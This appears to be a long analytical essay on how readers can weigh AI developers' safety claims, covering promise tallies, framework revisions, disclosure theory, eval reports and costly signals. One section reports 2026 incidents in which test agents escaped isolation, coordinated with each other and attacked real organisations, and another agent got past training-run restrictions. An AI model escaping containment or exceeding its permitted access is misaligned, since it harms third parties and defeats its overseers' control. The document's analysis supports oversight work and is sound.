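Likelihood ratios of 1.5 to 3 apply equally to every AI developer. But some developers have been publishing system cards, safety frameworks and promises to governments since 2023, and some of what they said has since proved true or false. A reader can use those cases to adjust the industry-wide rate towards a rate for one company.

### Keeping score

A developer's promises, such as a commitment to publish a report, should be tallied separately from its factual claims, such as a statement that staff monitor a test environment. A company can openly abandon a promise and still report facts honestly, so a poor record on one does not establish a poor record on the other.

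Before looking at outcomes, the reader should choose a set of documents, such as every framework and system card from the past three years, and list each specific promise or claim in them, including the dull ones. Starting from news stories will produce a list of scandals. The reader should also set the scoring rules beforehand, because many cases are hard to score, such as a report that arrives three weeks late or a promise that a company withdraws before it has to keep it. Several failures with one cause should count once, just as ten repetitions of an assurance are not ten pieces of evidence.

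Statisticians often use the beta distribution to combine a short list like this with a starting rate. It describes uncertainty about a proportion with two numbers, which work like counts of past successes and failures. New cases are simply added to the counts:

*expected rate = (kept at the start + kept since) ÷ (all cases at the start + all cases since)*

Suppose a reader starts with a weakly held estimate that developers keep 50% of their promises, equivalent to having seen two kept and two broken. This developer kept three of the eight resolved promises on the list. The reader's new estimate is (2 + 3) ÷ (4 + 8), or about 42%, which lies between the developer's raw score of 38% and the industry's rate of 50%. A reader with a firmer starting estimate, equivalent to ten kept and ten broken, would end at 46%.

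With only eight cases, the 95% interval around the 42% estimate is wide, running from 17% to 69%. If the developer had kept 30 promises out of 80, the same starting belief would give an estimate of 38%, with an interval of about 28% to 49%.

The 42% is a forecast for the developer's next promise of a similar kind. For factual claims, the record is used to update the false-claim rate, and only cases where the truth later turned out to be bad count. The reader who began 80% confident in the pathogen claim assumed a false-claim rate of 50%, which again gets the weight of four cases. If the developer gave false reassurance on three of four such occasions, the rate rises to 5 in 8, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new claim raises the reader's confidence to 86%. If it disclosed the problem on all four occasions, the rate falls to 2 in 8 and the claim raises the reader's confidence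 to 94%. With no record, the figure was 88%. The differences are small, but the bank that needed 90% confidence would buy only if the developer had disclosed the problem all four times.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from AI developers on testing, security and public reporting, which 16 companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

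AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the second set, which came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies joined at first and 20 in the end. They agreed to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk they would not accept, and not develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The table combines that list with Wang and colleagues' scores and the grades an outside panel gave the frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

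| Company | White House score | Framework published after Seoul pledge | Panel's grade for framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | B- |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | No | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes | Not graded |
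| Inflection | 37% | No | Not graded |
| Salesforce | 50% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | Did not sign | Not graded |
| Apple | 13% | Did not sign | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

OpenAI's 83% means that it satisfied 25 of the 30 items, not that it kept 25 promises and broke five. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public document, but only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could guard its model weights well and still get a zero because it published nothing about how it does so. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

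The individual items are more useful than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. A reader's list should contain mainly promises that a company had some reason to break, because keeping a promise that was good for business is weak evidence that the company will keep a burdensome one.

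How well developers kept the Seoul pledge depends heavily on the scoring rule. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). On a literal rule, the other 12 kept that part of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter rule days after the February 2025 deadline and found that ten of the original 16 had left at least one component unfulfilled. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework on time. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F.

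Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 developers' published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers concluded that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A reader tallying a developer's kept and broken commitments should leave these out but note how many there were.

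Who does the grading also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. But parts of the index favour developers. Its entry for Anthropic describes most of the company's framework as fully implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey answer. A reader who scored that as a kept promise would be using one of Anthropic's unverifiable claims as evidence for its other claims.

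### Promises that change after publication

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers change their safety frameworks without clearly saying so. Zhu collected the public versions of all 12 developers' frameworks, but the results cover only the seven developers that had issued more than one labelled version.

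Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the developer would test, what result would trigger action, how firmly the developer bound itself, or what it would disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

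Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not clearly announce 64% of them (95% interval 59% to 69%). The unannounced share falls to 30% if changes count as announced when the developer mentioned the general type of commitment without saying what had happened to it. OpenAI's first framework, for instance, said the company would continue to enable external research and government access for model releases. The second kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

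Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. If the 173 commitments that developers added are included, such changes make up 48% of all material changes. That is less alarming, though Meta alone made 57 of the additions.

Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict standard, they failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures are close, at 33% and 30%. Developers usually named the area they had loosened, but were less likely to say that they had loosened it.

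Combining each developer's revisions gives the following figures.

| Developer | Changes not clearly announced | Changes not mentioned at all | Existing commitments changed | Share of those weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57% | 24% | 32 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 62% | 24% | 117 | 88% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 27% | 39 | 59% |
| Meta | 67% | 42% | 24 | 46% |
| Naver | 71% | 25% | 15 | 73% |
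| Microsoft | 86% | 62% | 13 | 69% |
| xAI | No account published | No account published | 66 | 65% |

The table makes Anthropic look less open than it is. Zhu left five other revisions out of the totals because Anthropic had published a redline for each, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, so nothing in them was hidden. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

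The study's main weakness is that one person designed it and no other human coded the changes. Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and its Claude models did the first round of coding and all of the reliability checks. Anthropic has the second-highest share of weakenings, so there is no obvious favouritism, but a small bias would not be visible. Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which commitments had changed, but their agreement with Zhu on whether a developer had announced a change was, by the usual standard, too low for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking the disputed cases also cut the lenient figure from 53% to 30%, but the strict one only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure and the overall direction of change are therefore more reliable than the 30%.

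Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything, and weakening a commitment is different from breaking it. The study does support relying on promises for less time. A regulator who relies on a commitment in a framework should check that it is still in the newest version, and should read the framework itself instead of the announcement.

### Resolved cases

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Within a year both leaders of the team responsible had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving its share. That August the chief executive, Sam Altman, described the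 commitment more loosely, as 20% for "safety efforts" across the whole company. A strict scorer would call the promise broken, though a lenient one might leave it open until the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI has published no figures that would let anyone check.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in stages. In 2023 it committed to pause scaling its models whenever scaling outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that sentence with a commitment to act promptly to reduce interim risk, and Zhu found no mention of the replacement in its changelog. It still promised to stop training a sufficiently capable model until it had the required security in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise too, and it now commits to delay development only as long as it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

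Anthropic announced the February change openly and defended it at length. It said that it wanted commitments that were difficult but still achievable in the current environment, and that some risks required action by the whole industry. The argument has some force, because if one company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and the promise was valuable to readers because it did not depend on what they did. The change should count as a failure, or at least a withdrawal, in the promise tally, and as a point in Anthropic's favour in the candour tally. It does not mean that Anthropic will never pause, since in November the company postponed training its next generation of models without any such obligation. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges.

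Google and xAI have both published safety documents late. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, describing the release as experimental. A short model card followed about three weeks later and a fuller report towards the end of April. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but took six. It released Grok 4 that July and did not publish a model card until August. Late documents have some value, but nobody could use them to decide whether to adopt a model on the day it came out.

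Developers have also kept promises that were burdensome to keep. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to new models. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release that December and published their findings. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that might substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It applied those safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model could give such help. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders. It published a redline showing that change.

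On a strict rule that counts late and withdrawn promises as broken, the developers kept two of these six promises. On a lenient rule that accepts late documents and leaves out the computing pledge and the withdrawn pause, they kept all four that remain. If we start by assuming two kept and two broken promises and add these counts, the estimated rate of kept promises is 40% under the strict rule and 75% under the lenient one. Neither estimate describes any single company, because the six cases come from four developers and were chosen because they are well known. But the choice of rule changes the estimate so much that a reader has to make it before looking at the cases.

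### Claims that tests were isolated and monitored

Developers test whether their models can attack computer systems. Accepting these tests as safe means trusting developers' claims that the tests cannot reach real targets and that staff are watching. In July 2026 both claims proved false at OpenAI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked it between July 11 and 13. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. In August, after investigating, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

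The dates are the clearest evidence about OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test, and the victim went public first. If its staff had been watching closely enough to intervene, the company would have known sooner.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that it had configured wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, so at least one failure had gone undisclosed for about three months. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of candour if no victim was about to make the breaches public, but outsiders cannot tell whether one was. OpenAI deserves less credit for its admission, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but more for the detail that OpenAI and METR then published.

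These failures should raise the false-claim rate a reader assumes for both companies' statements about containment and monitoring. They are much weaker evidence about whether either company reports test scores accurately. Even for containment, one round of fixes may not be enough. OpenAI reported that another agent got past the restrictions on a training run on September 20, after the company had spent weeks strengthening its controls. OpenAI stopped the run and made the incident public within days, so its monitoring seems to have improved more than its isolation had. When Anthropic wrote in November that it had hardened its test environments, a reader had good reason to use a ratio near 1.5 and raise it only after some months without an incident.

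### How a record can mislead

The record has eight resolved cases, so one more kept promise would raise the 42% to 46%, and one more broken promise would lower it to 38%. Differences of that size are too small to justify preferring one developer to another.

The list can be biased in either direction because some outcomes never become public. A breach that no outsider discovers goes uncounted, and so does a test environment that works as described, because nobody writes a news story about it. Developers that search their own logs and publish what they find may therefore look worse than developers that never look. It helps to tally accuracy and candour separately, since a self-reported failure counts against the original claim but in favour of the company's candour. The reader can also calculate limits on the expected rate. For example, if the original list contained 12 promises, including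 four whose outcomes are unknown, the rate would be 56% if the developer kept all four and 31% if it broke all four.

A company's habits may change when people leave, and the two researchers who led OpenAI's 2023 computing pledge were gone within a year. One could therefore count cases from before a major change of leadership at half weight. If four of the five broken promises in the worked example were that old and the kept ones were all recent, the estimated rate of kept promises would rise from 42% to 50%. The rule has to apply to old kept promises as well, or a company could replace an executive to make its failures count for less while keeping full credit for its successes. The rule also deserves some suspicion, because new managers usually inherit the same investors and competitors.

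The hardest entries to score are statements that may not have been promises. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities. When it released Claude 3 a year later and presented it as better than its rivals, critics accused it of breaking its word, and some recalled that staff had given them stronger assurances in private. Defenders replied that the essay had only expressed a wish. Both sides had a point, because a company can benefit from an impression it never turned into a binding commitment. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, recommended that they explain their plans publicly but distinguish them from binding commitments.

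Until developers do that, a workable rule is to count a statement as a promise only if it appears in an official document and names both an act and a date or condition. Zhu's definition was broader, covering every commitment from "must" down to "may", so some of the weakened commitments in that study were never firm. Statements of intention can go on a separate list. They are still evidence, because a developer that regularly abandons its stated aims will probably abandon the next one too, even if it never breaks a promise.

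## Reading the claim itself: vague wording, selective reporting and silence

A developer's record gives a reader the same starting point for every claim of one kind, but the wording of those claims can differ a great deal. A developer might write that its model cannot guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, or that the model poses no significant additional biological risk. An experiment could contradict the first claim but hardly the second, because nobody has said how much risk is significant. Developers choose both how to word their claims and which results to publish. Economists have worked out how a speaker with a stake in the outcome makes these choices, and how far a listener can correct for them.

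### Why speakers with a stake are vague

A statement is cheap talk if it is no harder or riskier for the speaker to make when it is false than when it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a game in which a speaker who knows some fact can say anything about it, and a listener who cannot check has to act on what the speaker says.

Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (harmless), and the reader thinks every value equally likely. The developer knows the true number. The reader wants the most accurate estimate possible, while the developer wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 above the true number. The conflict is mild because the developer doesn't want to pass off a very dangerous model as harmless.

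Even this mild conflict prevents a developer from reporting exact figures credibly. If readers believed them, a developer whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then report 0.7 so that readers would still believe 0.6, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The reader will estimate the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants the reader to estimate 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every developer above that point prefers to say "above", so no developer gains by lying. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work, because the estimates would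 be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer at 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would falsely say "above".

The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) give the general rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 wide. A third range will not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the three would add up to 1.2. As the bias grows, the cut moves down towards 0, and at a bias of 0.25 the lower range disappears. At that bias or above, the developer's claims carry no information. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist but confirms the theorem.

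The most favorable claim always covers the widest range, so a reassurance is less informative than an admission, though it still has some value. Suppose the reader would use the model only if its safety were above 0.6, and thinks there is a 40% chance of that before the developer speaks. After hearing "above 0.3", the reader should raise that chance to 57%. The developer would always say this about a model above 0.6 and would say it half the time about a model below 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The drug trials suggested about the same starting ratio, though here it depends on the reader's threshold.

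Dean points out that the words are arbitrary and the speaker could use the names of football teams instead. What readers can infer from a phrase depends on when the developer would use it. Anthropic's statement that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" would be more informative if readers knew how much worse the evidence would have to be for the company to choose a weaker phrase.

The game assumes that readers know the size of the bias and that lying never harms the speaker, although some statements do more harm to an untruthful developer than to a truthful one. It also assumes a mild bias. A developer that wanted everyone to think its model perfectly safe, whatever the truth, would have a bias far above 0.25 whenever the model was dangerous, and no choice of words would help its readers. Dean adds that communication can fail even when the bias is small, because there is always an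 equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores the message.

### Facts that a developer can withhold but not fake

Outsiders can check some facts in a system card, such as a score on a public benchmark they can rerun. A developer can publish such a score or withhold it, but would be foolish to invent one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied sellers in this position and found that a buyer who is sceptical enough of silence can make a seller reveal everything.

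Ten hypothetical developers have models that scored 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 on a safety test, where higher is better. Readers know that each developer has a score, but nobody has published one, so they expect the average of 55 from everyone. The five developers with 60 or more gain by publishing, so they do. Readers can now work out that the silent developers average only 30, so those with 40 and 50 publish too. The remaining three average 20, which persuades the developer with 30 to publish, and then the one with 20 publishes to avoid being taken for a 15. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, so readers can infer its score.

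This reasoning requires a lot of the reader. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated reader who knows the relevant variables and the speaker's preferences may not need competing speakers to get all the information. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed reader, although it can help if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI developers compete for customers, but none gains by drawing attention to a test they would all fail. Outside critics have more reason to point out such a test.

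### When nobody knows whether the developer has the result

Company managers often keep quiet about their firms even though silence should look bad to investors. One explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt", which lets managers with sufficiently bad news be mistaken for managers who have no news.

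To calculate the size of the effect, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers know only how likely it is that a developer ran the test. A developer that ran it will publish its score if the score is better than what readers would assume from silence.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores it will withhold | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
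| 50% | below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 90% |

The cut-off is also the best estimate of a silent developer's score. A reader who is 90% sure that a developer ran a test should treat silence as a score of about 24, not the 50 they would assume if they ignored the silence. Even when readers are 99% sure, developers with the worst scores still don't report them.

Developers hide less when readers know more about which tests took place. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye), a firm discloses only information above a certain threshold, and that threshold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A public list of planned safety tests would have this effect, much as trial registration did for drugs, and it would not need to include the test questions.

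In this theory, as the Duke slides explain, managers either know the firm's value exactly or know nothing, so investors have no reason to doubt a figure once a manager discloses it. That assumption does not fit AI developers, who do not know exactly how dangerous their models are. Their tests can miss a capability, so readers should discount the results developers publish as well as be wary of those they leave out.

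People are less wary of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

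Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because developers seldom publish the results they left out. A professional evaluator may do better than a laboratory participant. But a journalist or customer will probably notice what is in a card more readily than what is missing, and developers can expect this.

### Results that do not lead to the conclusion

A developer can publish its scores and still be vague about what they mean. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests for dangerous capabilities. It concluded that the companies usually did not explain why their models' results, which often looked strong, showed that the models were safe.

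OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its High threshold. Its o3 model equalled or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the other that OpenAI thought the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

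A conclusion can be true even if the developer does not explain it. Stein-Perlman wrote that DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that its models were indeed harmless, even though the company had not stated a threshold. The omission matters more when the scores are high, as o3's were. "On the cusp" is then like "above 0.3" in Crawford and Sobel's game, because it could describe anything from a weak model to one just short of the threshold.

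One commenter on the article defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to keep track of a long task or learn as it goes, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use in real life. If that is right, only a low score can reassure. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge probably cannot guide anyone through making a pathogen. A high score leaves the question open and should never make readers more confident that the model is safe. A developer that still concludes it is safe needs other evidence, without which readers have only the developer's word.

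Low scores can mislead too, because testers may not draw out everything a model can do. Meta had relied on some cybersecurity tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was not dangerous, but that Meta's reasoning was wrong. DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits to choosing striking examples, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

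Anthropic's scores on RE-Bench, an AI research test, are harder to interpret. On a subset of the tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepts there may be a good reason for the difference but thinks Anthropic should have given it.

### When the claim rests on safeguards

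Within a few months the main claim had changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now argued that their filters would stop people from misusing the models and their security would stop extremists from stealing them.

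In Stein-Perlman's view, OpenAI and especially Anthropic published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that the filters were robust, though not a complete argument. DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards and did not even say that it used filters to block dangerous answers. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

A modest security claim can be more believable than a bold one. DeepMind said it had reached SL2, the second of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. xAI said its security would stop a motivated non-government attacker from stealing the information critical to its model. Neither company offered evidence. Stein-Perlman finds DeepMind's claim entirely credible, though he thinks SL2 is too weak for such models. He finds xAI's claim very implausible, partly because even Google does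 not claim that much.

Anthropic said it was highly protected against organised criminals and corporate spies, but it had just excluded some insiders from its security standard. Stein-Perlman argues that these insiders probably include many employees. Outsiders can often break into an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its own staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

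It matters to the reader whether a claim rests on a model's limited abilities or on its safeguards, because safeguards can fail after release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results both before and after they add safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but had not published results for the finished products. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place.

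Bowen and colleagues could not get the unprotected models, so they used chemistry questions too harmless to trigger safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
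| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published only the right-hand column, o1 would have looked as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have had a more knowledgeable assistant. If they had published only the middle column, readers could not have told o1 from GPT-4o. All four models are now old, and answering exam questions is a poor proxy for helping someone in a laboratory, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of the danger.

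A developer might reasonably worry that publishing a high score from tests without safeguards would attract attackers to its model. Bowen and colleagues therefore propose that developers disclose at least whether the model crossed a threshold fixed in advance. They also want government agencies to test the versions without safeguards.

### Gaps in 2026

Developers have good reasons to keep test questions and some technical details secret, but those reasons do not explain why a developer would not disclose what score would have counted as failure. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better testing would cost more.

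Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 contains some of what Stein-Perlman asked for in 2025, because the graders' estimates of working time give readers a human comparison. But Mowshowitz's complaint about the CB-2 threshold is the same one Stein-Perlman made about Sonnet 4. OpenAI does describe what would qualify for a Critical rating, though not as a score. Documents from two companies are too few to show a trend.

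Documentation is thinner for many open-weight models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card, a short document that describes the model, and 376 of the cards had fields about safety. The safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how the model was tested or what went wrong. More popular models were no better documented. The study relied largely on counting keywords, which shows whether developers mention a risk but not how carefully they looked for it. Silence is also less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because outsiders can download the weights and run the missing tests themselves.

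### Questions to put to a claim

If a developer does not say what result would have contradicted its claim, a reader can try to work this out from the card. If the developer would have made the same claim whatever the scores on the published tests, those tests give no reason to believe it beyond the developer's word.

A clear answer can be much stronger evidence than a vague one. In the earlier calculation, the developer's tests missed a capability 20% of the time and its staff misreported 31% of the cases they detected, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Suppose the developer had instead announced a failing score before testing and published the actual score afterward. Staff could then hide a failure only by inventing a number, which might happen 5% of the time. The false-claim rate would fall from 45% to 24%, and the ratio would rise to about 4. A reader who was 80% confident that the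 capability was absent would become 94% confident instead of 90%.

That improvement depends on who set the threshold and when. A developer that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score. Readers can check for this by comparing the date of the test with the date of the safety framework, and by checking whether the threshold moved between versions, as Anthropic's security standard did. A threshold deserves more weight if outsiders proposed it or if the developer fixed it before training the model.

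Finally, readers should check whether the developer has left out any tests or caveats that it reported for an earlier model. Silence about a test is most informative in this case, because the developer has already shown that it can run the test. Caveats can also go missing. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one set of biology questions "saturated" and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. For Claude 4, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold without repeating the warning or mentioning that it had given one.

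Missing results can outweigh a reassurance. Suppose a developer drops its main pathogen test from a new system card. It might do so for 10% of harmless models, because it has found a better test, and for 30% of dangerous ones. The omission alone lowers a reader's confidence that the model is harmless from 80% to 57%. If the card also contains the usual sentence about pathogens, and that sentence is twice as likely to appear for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, confidence recovers only to 73%, still lower than before the reader saw the card. If the card explains the change and gives results from the replacement test, the reader should regain most of the confidence lost through the omission. Otherwise the reader can ask the developer whether it ran the old test. The developer knows the answer, so if it declines to reply, it no longer has the benefit of the doubt that Dye described.

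## What the developer gave up: costly signals and admissions

A developer can publish every score it has and still shade the conclusion, because a false claim is as easy to write as a true one. Readers therefore often look at what the company gave up, for example by pausing training, shelving a finished model or letting outsiders read its records. Such a sacrifice supports the developer's claim only if a developer making a false claim would have been less likely to do the same.

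### When a cost is evidence

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, analyzes how job applicants can signal ability that employers cannot see. If able students find a degree easier to get than others do, the degree can reveal ability even when the course taught nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) quotes Spence's later definition of such a signal as an activity with a cost that "varies with product quality".

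Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to both a careful developer and a careless one. Letting outside inspectors search its records for a year would cost the careful developer $30 million, mostly in staff time. It would cost the careless one $150 million, because the inspectors would find failures it would have to repair and explain to customers. The careful developer lets them in because it comes out $70 million ahead, while the careless one refuses because it would lose $50 million.

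Now suppose the developers could instead spend $90 million on an institute for safety research. The cost is the same for both, and each would come out $10 million ahead, so a reader learns nothing from seeing the institute open. If it cost $110 million, neither would build it. No price would lead one developer to build it and not the other, even though the $90 million institute costs the careful developer three times as much as the inspection did.

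A signal that costs both developers the same can still distinguish the careful one from the careless one if the careless one has less to gain. If the careless developer expects someone to expose it within months, the reputation might be worth only $60 million to it, less than the institute costs. But if outsiders cannot check the claim, that may never happen.

In practice, some careless developers would let inspectors in and some careful ones would not. If 80% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones did so, letting inspectors in would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the developer being careful. That is evidence about the company, and only indirectly about its models. In the earlier pathogen example, proof that the staff were candid raised the reader's confidence only from 88% to 90%, because most of the false claims came from tests that had missed the capability.

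### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this thinking to AI. It borrows four mechanisms from Quek, a political scientist who studies how states make threats and promises believable. The mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next.

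| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | A large testing facility |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret |

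Quek also ran experiments on which signals people find credible, which are not always the ones they should. For three of the mechanisms, a signal persuaded participants more than a free one only when its cost was high. Reducible costs made signals more persuasive even when the costs were low.

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender is penalized for backing down. That describes tied hands well, but a developer that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether or not it keeps its promises. None of the four mechanisms guarantees Spence's condition, either. A careless company with enough cash can build the facility too, and a public commitment ties a company's hands only if breaking it harms the company. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, so investors can't have penalized it much.

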